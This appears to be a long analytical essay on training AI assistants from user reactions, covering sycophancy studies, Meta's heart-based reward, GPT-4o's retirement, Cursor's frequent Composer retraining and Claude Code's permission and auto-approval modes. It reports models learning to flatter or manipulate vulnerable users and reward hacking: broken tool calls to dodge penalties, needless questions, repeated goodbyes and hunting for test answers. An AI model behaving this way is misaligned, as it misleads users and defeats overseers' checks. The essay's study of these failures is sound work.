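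A test that averages over all users could easily miss this. If the model harmed every gameable user and nobody else, 98 per cent of users would still get good advice, and the other 2 per cent would give the model a thumbs-up. The model trained with 2 per cent gameable users scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed in data from ordinary safety training. This improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy scenario, even when it made up 75 per cent of the data. Second, they had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but it backfired in the booking scenario, where the trained model stopped lying about successful bookings and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

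The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce selective manipulation, but not how often it would happen in a real product. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers, and they acknowledge that one scenario was unrealistic. Conversations lasted only one or two turns. They argue that the same result could occur if only a small minority of real users rewarded harmful answers, which is plausible for people who want encouragement to do something they will regret. It is less clear that a real chatbot would have such good clues about who those people are.

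### When the model can't tell who wants flattery

In a November 2026 follow-up, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues looked at what happens without those clues. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to make simulated users feel better. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of such users from zero to half and tested the resulting models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault.

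Before training, the model told roughly 34 per cent of the posters who were at fault that they were not in the wrong, and named nothing they had done wrong. Training without validation-seekers left this share unchanged. Each ten-percentage-point increase in validation-seekers raised the share by three to four points, so it would rise by roughly 15 to 20 points if they made up half of the users.

The model still distinguished people who were at fault from people who weren't about as well as before, but it was more likely to side with both. When the researchers told the model during training what each user wanted, it mostly flattered the users who wanted flattery, much as Williams and colleagues had found.

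Asking the model for honesty barely helped. Among posters at fault, the rise was 11 points for those who asked the model to tell them directly if they were in the wrong, and 13 points for those who didn't ask. The untrained model had barely responded to such requests either, so a newer and larger model might do better. But users who want candour can't assume that asking for it in the chat will undo the effects of training on other people's reactions.

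Most of the effect remained when Zhang and colleagues replaced the users' emotional reactions with a more neutral reward, another model's rating of each whole conversation. That model had no information about what the user privately wanted, but the conversations it rated still included the user's reactions. As in OpenAI's case, the usual tests showed little sign of the problem. The Qwen models' scores on a standard sycophancy benchmark stayed within about four points of the original. These users were simulated too, and the study covered only emotional conversations, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to ChatGPT.

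### Meta's training on hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's test of this kind of training on real users of the Meta AI chatbot. Users can add a heart, or "Love" reaction, to a message, but only about 0.1 per cent of messages get one. Meta trained a model to predict which messages would get a heart, then used its prediction as one part of the reward, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety.

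They compared three versions in live use, each on at least a million user messages:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 throughout. The training increased hearts by 28 per cent, as Meta intended, but that means only about 280 more hearts per million messages. Everyone who got that version received more cheerful replies, including the great majority who never gave a heart.

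People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still chatting. This is a small case of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in a way the designers did not intend. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

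Han and colleagues chose hearts because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week. But this correlation doesn't show that the hearts caused anyone to return, and people also return to things they later wish they had used less.

A later Meta team was more cautious about training on users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how the team trained the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found users' reactions too noisy to be the main reward and relied mostly on trained annotators' judgements. To select example answers for training, it still used predictions of whether a user would continue the chat and whether they would give a thumbs-up.

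The company still aimed to make people chat more, and its estimates could mislead it. One version beat its predecessor 70.7 per cent of the time according to a scoring model trained on user traffic, yet a measure of how much people chatted fell by 2.9 per cent. After that, the team treated any win rate above 65 per cent as a warning sign.

The project also offers some evidence that training for engagement need not weaken control. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6 to 5.8 per cent between the second and eighth versions. But much of this improvement probably came from the annotators, who marked violations and rewrote bad replies, and most of these versions came before the public launch.

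### How much of the flattery comes from ratings

Removing ratings from training wouldn't necessarily produce a candid assistant. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three families of open models after each stage of training. Once the models had learned from example answers, but before any training on people's preferences, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

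This is good evidence that flattery often has other sources, such as the example answers that developers choose, but it doesn't rule out a role for ratings in OpenAI's case. Yang and colleagues studied fixed sets of preferred and rejected answers, which may not resemble millions of thumbs-up from people rating replies about their own lives. GPT-4o also became noticeably more sycophantic from one update to the next, and even a modest effect from ratings could matter a great deal if it added to an existing tendency.

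### One user's rating, everybody's assistant

If someone carelessly filed a message, a Maes mail agent might later misfile that person's mail. A thumbs-up in ChatGPT can contribute to a change that affects every user, and OpenAI counted 500 million weekly users in April 2025. No single rating has a noticeable effect, so no user can correct the model by rating more carefully.

ChatGPT's users also had no way to keep the previous version. They could write custom instructions asking for blunter answers, or stop using the product. OpenAI later restored the old version for everyone, including users who had liked the new one.

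Makers can offer more choice than this. OpenAI has let developers' software request dated versions of its models through its API. The oldest version of GPT-4o, from 13 May 2024, was available there for more than two years. Keeping old versions running costs money, and a safety flaw in one of them would persist for as long as people used it. But even a few more weeks with the old version would give users time to compare it with the new one.

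### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but restored it for paying subscribers after many users objected. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. Others found GPT-5 robotic and missed GPT-4o's warmth.

The reprieve lasted about six months. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. The company said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some users objected that the figure was low because OpenAI had put the model behind a paywall and made a newer one the default. Given the size of ChatGPT's audience, 0.1 per cent could still be hundreds of thousands of people. Business and education customers kept the model inside their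 custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

Developers could use GPT-4o through the API for longer than users could in ChatGPT. OpenAI scheduled the oldest version's removal from the API for 23 October 2026, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date GPT-4o leaves the API. The QbitAI article also describes a campaign, Keep4o, that was still running eight months after the model left ChatGPT. One supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the weights of retired models, without the training data or methods, so that people could run GPT-4o themselves.

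The Decoder describes GPT-4o as known for its people-pleasing style, and some users valued the model enough to campaign for it for over a year. They had used it long enough to know what they were asking for, so their preference is hard to dismiss as a momentary reaction to a compliment. A single default can't suit both them and people who want blunt criticism.

### The case for keeping ratings

Ratings are one of the few ways ordinary users can influence a model. If OpenAI stopped using them, its own staff and paid annotators would have even more say over how ChatGPT behaves. Han and colleagues argue that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share the priorities of the people who use the product. Ratings also catch faults, because a thumbs-down, as OpenAI points out, usually means something went wrong.

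This is a good argument for listening to users, but a rating gives them influence without much control. Someone who gives an answer a thumbs-up doesn't know which of its traits the training will reinforce or how much weight OpenAI will put on the rating, whereas a voter knows the options and sees the result.

Users had far more effect when they complained in words. They described a pattern across many answers, which they couldn't do with a thumbs-up on one answer, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. A developer could collect such judgements by asking people about a version after several weeks of use, or by showing them honest and flattering answers side by side. OpenAI has said it will give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which would help if the company measures more than whether people come back. The majority's preference would still decide for everyone unless users could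 also choose between versions.

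## Cursor's Composer: a new model version every five hours

OpenAI made about five major updates to GPT-4o in a year. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor, described how it could release a new version of its own coding model, Composer, several times a day. Composer works as an agent that reads a programmer's files, runs commands and edits code, and Cursor was training it on how programmers reacted to that work. Updating this often lets a company fix a fault within hours, but a programmer might get used to one version in the morning and be working with another by the afternoon.

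### Learning when not to suggest anything

Cursor first used this kind of training on Tab, a simpler product that guesses a programmer's next edit as they type. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept the guess, or keeps typing to ignore it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wrote in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (September 2025) that wrong guesses distract people, and that sometimes even a perfect model couldn't know what the programmer would do next. In those cases they wanted Tab to show nothing.

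GitHub Copilot, a competing product, used a separate filter for this. According to a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar that Jackson and colleagues cite, the filter scored each suggestion using 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15 per cent. Cursor instead trained the model itself to hold back. In the simplified version of the reward that Jackson and colleagues give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

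0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for a suggestion is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 0.25, so a model that maximises the reward will make suggestions only above that threshold. Cursor never asks the model to estimate p, but the engineers presume that it learns an estimate internally.

Horvitz's rule gives the same threshold. An unwanted suggestion loses 0.25 relative to showing nothing and a wanted one gains 0.75, so the threshold is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75) = 0.25. Horvitz's and Maes's users could change the threshold, but Cursor's engineers chose one target for everybody and trained it into the weights, where users can't adjust it. A separate filter like Copilot's could include a slider that lets users set the threshold themselves.

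The new Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate, so they accepted about as many as before for the same amount of typing. If they had previously accepted 300 suggestions out of 1,000, they would now accept about 303 out of 790, and the number of unwanted ones would fall from 700 to 487. According to the company's own figures, then, the assistant became less intrusive by learning from use.

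### Why old data won't do

Cursor trained Tab with a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning. Each update depends on how often the model takes each action, so it needs a sample of what the current version does. Once the weights change, the old records describe a different model. If the old version suggested deleting a line in half of all cases of a certain kind, and the new version did so in 1 per cent of them, the old records would contain 50 times too many deletions.

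Stale data can also push a change too far. If programmers dislike long comments in their code, training on their reactions will make the comments shorter. Training again on the same reactions would shorten them further, even if the new version's comments were already about right.

Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before it can work out the next improvement. For Tab, releasing a version and collecting the data took one and a half to two hours. This approach is unusual. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, describes most use of feedback in the field as passive and offline, with developers extracting it from old logs for a later round of training.

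### The five-hour cycle

Composer gets most of its training before customers use it. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further training on code and general knowledge, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning, mostly in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulating a programmer's computer is much easier than simulating the programmer. A model may also behave differently in a simulation. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell that an environment is fake and then tries tricks to get a better reward.

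Cursor's remedy is to add training on real users, in a repeating cycle:

1. Cursor gives users the current checkpoint and records how they respond to its work.
2. Its software turns billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from these interactions into rewards.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust all the weights and produces a new checkpoint.
4. Cursor tests the new checkpoint to see whether it has become significantly worse at anything.
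5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it and the cycle starts again.

One round takes about five hours. The tests in step 4 include CursorBench, which Epoch AI describes as a set of ambiguous, multi-file tasks taken from real Cursor sessions. It scores correctness, so it should catch a version that writes worse code but is less likely to catch one that explains less or makes bolder edits. When Cursor announced a later model, Composer 2.5, it acknowledged that existing benchmarks don't capture qualities such as communication style well.

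### What the results leave out

Cursor tested the method by giving some users of Composer 1.5 the newly trained version and comparing them with others:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, but the first two are small. Jackson and colleagues don't report the starting values, the number of users, the margin of error or how many cycles the improvement took. They also don't say whether the percentages are relative. If they are, and 80 in 100 edits stayed in the code before, about 82 would now. Similarly, if 100 in 1,000 users sent a dissatisfied message before, about 97 would now.

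*Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes similar measurements that Cursor takes when it tests changes to the software around its models. Cursor checks what fraction of the code the agent wrote remains after fixed periods. A language model also reads the user's next messages and judges whether they were satisfied. A user who pastes in an error report counts as dissatisfied, while moving on to the next feature is "a strong signal the agent did its job".

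These measures would catch many ordinary failures. But code can stay in place for months with a security hole in it, and someone may move on because they have a deadline. The measures also don't cover whether programmers could foresee Composer's changes or understood the code they kept. The tests share a weakness with OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT-4o, because both judge a model partly by the same kind of reactions that trained it.

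There is little independent evidence. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an experiment in which the developers of RLinf, a training framework, copied the Tab method. They modified a free code-completion tool to report a rejection whenever the user did not press Tab within ten seconds. They didn't have enough users, so they had another language model score the completions from 0 to 10 instead. After training on about 3,000 examples, a small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9, slightly above that of a model about 20 times its size. The experiment supports the claim that this kind of training can raise a score quickly, but it doesn't show that programmers would have preferred the result, and it didn't involve an agent like Composer. Few groups outside a large company could repeat Cursor's experiment properly, because it needs a constant supply of real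 users.

### Broken tool calls

Reward hacking, which made Meta's chatbot say goodbye too often, can also affect code. For example, if the reward favours simple functions, a model might split its code into needlessly small functions. Cursor found two cases of reward hacking when training Composer on real users.

The first involved tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not count against it.

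The model doesn't need anything like a plan for this effect to occur. Suppose that on a certain type of hard task, Composer makes a normal attempt 95 times in 100 and a broken call the other five times. Most of the normal attempts fail, so training makes them less likely. Because the probabilities must add up to one, broken calls become more likely, even though they never earned a reward. After enough rounds, the model may break most of its calls on such tasks.

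A programmer would see the agent fail when the work gets difficult. Heule and Katz add that failed calls stay in the text the model works from, which wastes tokens and makes its later decisions worse. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as failures. If a success earns 1 and a failure −1, even an attempt with a 20 per cent chance of success has an expected reward of −0.6, which is better than the −1 for a broken call.

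### Questions that put off risky edits

In the other case, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to ask the user a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Cursor wanted Composer to ask when a request was ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward, which Jackson and colleagues don't explain further, meant that the incentive to ask never reversed. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed the drop through its monitoring and changed the reward.

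In a simple model, the reward for asking a question determines when editing is the better choice. Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if they reject it, and q is the chance that they keep it. The expected reward for editing is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. If a question earns k, editing is better when 2q − 1 > k, which means q > (1 + k) / 2.

| Reward for asking (k) | Chance of being kept above which the model edits without asking |
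|---|---|
| +0.4 | 70% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −0.4 | 30% |
| −0.8 | 10% |

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy up a file, and the agent has a 40 per cent chance of making the change the user wants. The agent asks for clarification if asking carries no reward or penalty, but edits the file if asking carries a penalty of 0.4. The user's request and the agent's uncertainty are the same in both cases.

People tend to regard an assistant's questions as a safeguard. They might reasonably assume that it asks when it is unsure and doesn't ask when the request is clear. Cursor's experience shows that training can make both assumptions wrong. Cursor reported that Composer asked too many questions, which is annoying but mostly harmless. A reward that penalized questions would produce too few, and the user might not notice until an unwanted edit caused trouble. Amazon's engineers openly chose to have Alexa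 rewrite requests without asking first, whereas nobody at Cursor chose Composer's excess of questions.

Cursor has since paid more attention to this behaviour. Lee Robinson, who works on model behaviour there, said in a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026) that the company tests when an agent should push back or ask, and when it should trust a user who has already confirmed a decision. He added that users want different balances between the two. A single set of weights can adapt somewhat if users state their preference, but Cursor still chooses the default.

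### Whether real users expose the tricks

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model trains on live use, since the model can exploit any flaw in how Cursor collects and scores reactions. They argue that hacking is also harder to get away with, because real users have work to finish and are less forgiving than a simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. Each attempted hack therefore shows Cursor a flaw in its training process.

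This argument has some merit, because simulations allow some tricks that rarely work on real tasks. Robinson described agents that looked through a project's Git history, the record of earlier versions, to find the solution to a test problem. Others searched the internet for copies of public tests that included the answers. When a programmer asks for a feature that nobody has written yet, there is no such answer to find. Cursor also warned that Composer 2.5 was more prone to reward hacking because of its training on synthetic tasks, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2.

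But users don't seem to have exposed the excessive questions. Cursor caught the problem by watching the editing rate, and Jackson and colleagues don't say how they discovered the broken tool calls. Their argument also holds only if, as they say themselves, the reward truly captures what users want.

People often accept work because correcting it would take more effort than living with it. Suppose Composer writes a function that is twice as long as it needs to be, and shortening it would take 20 minutes. The programmer keeps it, and the edit counts in Composer's favour. If thousands of people make the same sensible decision, the training won't discourage padding and may encourage it. The blogger Changkun found that AI coding often moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing it, with attention and trust in short supply. When programmers have less time to review code, their keeping it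 is weaker evidence that the code is good.

Cursor's claim is convincing for failures that get in the user's way, such as code that won't run, but weak for faults that don't seem worth the effort of finding or fixing at the time. Cursor could test for those faults by paying experienced programmers to review a random sample of accepted edits, then comparing their verdicts with the rewards.

### The version behind "Auto"

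Cursor released its frequently updated checkpoints through Auto, a setting that chooses a model for each request. According to a reply in the forum thread *Is auto the same as composer?*, Auto might send a request to Composer, Claude, Gemini or another model. The model can also change from step to step within a session, according to a reply in another thread, *Hello Guys*. A programmer who notices a change in behaviour therefore can't easily tell whether Auto has picked a different model or Cursor has retrained the same one.

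In the summer of 2026, a customer asked which models Auto was using (*Which models are behind Cursor Auto mode?*). Judging partly by how fast the answers came, they believed that Auto used to send difficult tasks to Anthropic's Claude Opus and now sent nearly everything to Composer 2.5. Cursor's representative said that the company had no public list of Auto's models, that the selection varied with the customer's plan and current capacity, and that they couldn't confirm or deny a specific change without checking the logs. The representative asked for some request IDs, which may be unavailable to customers who have turned on Privacy Mode.

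In July 2026 Cursor introduced a new routing system for companies. It hides the chosen model's name by default. Administrators can display the name at the start of each response, but Cursor recommends keeping it hidden so that people judge results "on their own merit". This is a fair way to compare models, since a famous name might influence people's opinions, but it is less helpful to someone who has learned that one model tends to edit too much and wants to know when to check more carefully. GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026) explains that its automatic setting shows the model's name when the user hovers over a response, so hiding the name isn't technically necessary. A company's administrators can also lock everyone's Cursor to Auto.

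Where the company allows it, users can choose a model manually, which Cursor's representative recommended to anyone who wants predictability. Users who choose Claude avoid Composer's updates, but those who choose Composer by name may still get them, because a label such as "Composer 1.5" can cover many checkpoints. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether these users receive the same updates as people on Auto. Programmers can usually undo a bad edit, but Cursor describes no way for them to return to an earlier checkpoint.

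Even the origin of a model can be unclear. Cursor didn't mention at first that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. After users found out, Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, is built on the same model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third in an independent coding comparison, behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, at a much lower cost than Anthropic's.

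Cursor announced that it then trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including developers' interactions with agents. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Cursor's announcements of Composer 2.5 and Grok 4.5 emphasise harder tasks and more data, so it is unclear whether either model went through the five-hour cycle.

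### Feedback after hours of unattended work

At the time of writing, users typically reacted within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expected agents to start working in the background and return to the user only every few hours. They thought feedback would then be less frequent but "crisper", because the user would judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

Longer tasks don't fit well with a five-hour cycle. If a task takes eight hours, feedback on it arrives after Cursor has replaced the version that started it. Cursor could train on the replaced version's data, which causes problems, or release new versions less often. Fewer releases would probably suit users who value predictability.

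It also becomes harder to tell what the user's feedback refers to. Robinson said that a long run can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a single bad result doesn't show which decision caused it. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted short hints, such as a list of available tools, at the point where the model had gone wrong, and trained the model towards what it would have done with the hint. This works when a person or another program can locate the mistake, which a user who comes back after eight hours and writes "the login page is broken" usually can't do.

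Cursor's Projects feature, released in beta in autumn 2026, has one agent plan the work and delegate it to as many as thousands of others. *Cursor lance Projects en version bêta* reports that it can keep working for months and take on recurring jobs without being asked. *SpaceX傘下のAIコーディングツール「Cursor」が「Grok Build」に刷新* (ITmedia, 2026) reports that users of Grok Build can manage tens to hundreds of agents in parallel, and that some agents can continue after the user closes their laptop. Someone who returns to that much work can run the program to see whether it does what they asked, but they are unlikely to read every edit. They may give clear feedback on the visible result and almost none on the rest of the work.

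Questions also cause longer delays when the agent works unattended. If it stops to ask at midnight, it may sit idle until morning, and a user who finds it waiting is likely to be annoyed. A reward based on such reactions would push the model to ask less. But a wrong guess early in a long task does more damage than one in a short task, because hours of later work may depend on it. Cursor could reduce this risk by letting users list, before they leave, the decisions the agent must ask them about, and by enforcing that list in software outside the model, where training can't change it.

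## Claude Code: how users approve and interrupt multi-step work

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users list the actions that require their approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program around the model enforces these permission rules, so prompts cannot change what they allow. The main change with use is in how people supervise the agent. Many begin by approving each command and later let the agent run, stopping it when something looks wrong. It is harder to establish whether they still catch important mistakes.

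### What a long task asks of the user

Until August 2026, new sessions normally started in what Anthropic now calls Manual mode. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that in this mode Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The user can approve the action, refuse it, or tell the program not to ask again about commands of that kind.

Multi-step work can produce many approval prompts. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session the user sent about four messages, each of which led to around ten actions, and sometimes more than 100. Some actions only read files and need no approval. If half of all actions needed it, a typical session would produce about 20 prompts, and a single run of 100 actions would produce 50. Answering those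 50 at ten seconds each would take more than eight minutes, and the user couldn't leave the desk because the prompts would be spread over the whole run. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said that stopping to click every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

Each approval prompt also gives the user less information than it seems to. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports from users of agents and found that the approval step had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything, so the user would have to read it to judge the request properly.

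Few people still read each request carefully after dozens of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's prompts, and a later Anthropic article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97 per cent. These figures don't prove that people stopped reading, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user who refused only dangerous ones would approve 99.9 per cent.

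An experiment in the later article gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

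The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have done them no harm, so people may do better with their own files. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random, and testers who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. But the overall figure is so low that even tripling it would leave most of the dangerous commands approved.

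People describe their own habits more favourably. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 per cent said they read the requests carefully, while 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time. More than three quarters said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. If that is accurate, they are focusing on the requests that most need scrutiny, though a survey can't show whether they recognise those requests in practice.

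Users pay more attention to plans than to permission prompts. When Claude Code proposes a plan before starting work, they reject it 39 per cent of the time, though some of these rejections reflect a preference for another approach rather than vigilance. In the 400,000 sessions Anthropic analysed, users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. This may explain the difference, because a plan covers the part of the work users still think of as theirs, while a permission prompt usually covers the part they have handed over.

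### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used records of real sessions to track how supervision changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

More experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic defines a turn as lasting from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is stopped. If each turn is equally likely to be interrupted, the chance of at least one interruption in a four-turn session would rise from about 19 to 31 per cent.

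The agent also stops on its own to ask questions, more often than people interrupt it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35 per cent of the stops Anthropic classified, it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11 per cent it asked for approval before acting. However, Cursor's experience with Composer showed that an agent's questions may reflect its training rewards as much as its uncertainty. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

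Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds. Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause and that people were also setting bigger tasks or trusting the agent more.

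### Selective supervision or less supervision

Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when needed, so they aren't necessarily giving up oversight. This is plausible, because users who turn off approval prompts can no longer refuse a bad command there and should interrupt more often. Stopping the agent when it goes wrong is also real oversight. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2 per cent of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents.

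The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more critical, noting that even experienced users leave more than 90 per cent of the work uninterrupted. Most turns may need no correction, so a low interruption rate isn't a failure in itself. But a turn contains about ten actions, so interrupting 9 per cent of turns means roughly one interruption per 110 actions. Approval prompts would have given users a chance to refuse many of those actions beforehand.

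A larger difficulty is that both of Anthropic's figures are averages, and they don't show whether the people who auto-approve are the ones who interrupt. Two very different patterns would produce the same results, if sessions in both modes have the same number of turns:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions auto-approved | 20% | 40% |
| **If auto-approvers watch closely:** turns they interrupt | 21% | 21% |
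| Turns interrupted by people approving manually | 1% | 1% |
| **If auto-approvers never interrupt:** turns they interrupt | 0% | 0% |
| Turns interrupted by people approving manually | 6.25% | 15% |
| Average in both patterns | 5% | 9% |

Experienced users may be supervising Claude Code by interrupting it instead of approving each step, or 40 per cent of their sessions may run with nobody stepping in. The truth is probably somewhere between the two, and Anthropic could clarify it by publishing interruption rates for auto-approved sessions alone.

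Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32 per cent of interruptions. Another 17 per cent came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent because the user had received enough help. Some corrections may have averted disasters, but much of this is ordinary steering, and a user who steers often can still miss a command that deletes a database.

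Experienced users are also an unusual group. The data on experience cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People who had a bad accident in their first month may have left before they could count as experienced. Anthropic points out that those who stayed may also have taken on harder tasks, which need more correction. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if people let it run for longer, and outsiders cannot check its records.

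Users' own changes to their settings give some support to the pessimistic reading. By June 2026, 62 per cent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Many users had also written rules that always let Claude Code run programs in a language such as Python, which in practice allows nearly anything, whether or not it is safe to run without approval.

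To tell whether users' supervision is getting better or worse, researchers would need to follow the same people over time, on tasks of similar difficulty, and measure the share of harmful actions they stop before damage occurs. If supervision is becoming more selective, that share should hold steady or rise while the number of approvals falls. Researchers could also test experienced users who had agreed to take part by showing them harmless imitations of dangerous actions in their own projects, with approval prompts turned off. Anthropic's testers were all answering prompts, so their poor results show that approving each action works badly but leave open how well watching works.

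### Who can judge an agent's work

Users who stop approving steps have to judge the agent's results. Anthropic's study of expertise rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It counted a session as a "verified success" if the user appeared to get what they wanted and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices had verified successes in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users rated intermediate or above.

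Knowing the subject mattered more than working in software. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 per cent of the time and everyone else 29 per cent. Anthropic's example is an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce and notices when it mishandles a month-end case. The accountant can oversee the script better than a programmer who knows no accounting.

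The accountant may still be unable to tell whether a command would overwrite last year's records. The study measured whether people got what they wanted, so a session that left a security hole could still count as a success. The link with expertise also comes partly from how the study rated expertise. One sign it used was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so people who caught mistakes tended to be rated as experts.

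Even so, the results suggest a problem with handing over more work as trust grows. When a session ran into trouble, novices recovered and reached a verified success only 4 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for experts. A novice who has watched 20 tasks go smoothly may feel ready to let the agent work on its own, but has learned little about what to do when one goes wrong. Software is also easier to check than most work, as Anthropic notes, because people can run and test it before release.

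### Auto mode: a classifier in place of the prompt

Anthropic introduced auto mode to address approval fatigue. In this mode a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic first offered it to Team customers as an opt-in preview (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In current versions, terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise.

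The program first applies the user's own rules, including any that require a prompt. It then allows low-risk actions, such as reading files and most edits inside the project. The rest go to the classifier, which examines the user's request and the agent's next action, and blocks actions that seem destructive or go beyond the request. In the version Anthropic described at launch, a quick check was biased towards blocking, and a slower one re-examined whatever the quick check had flagged. After a block, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to prompting the user for approval.

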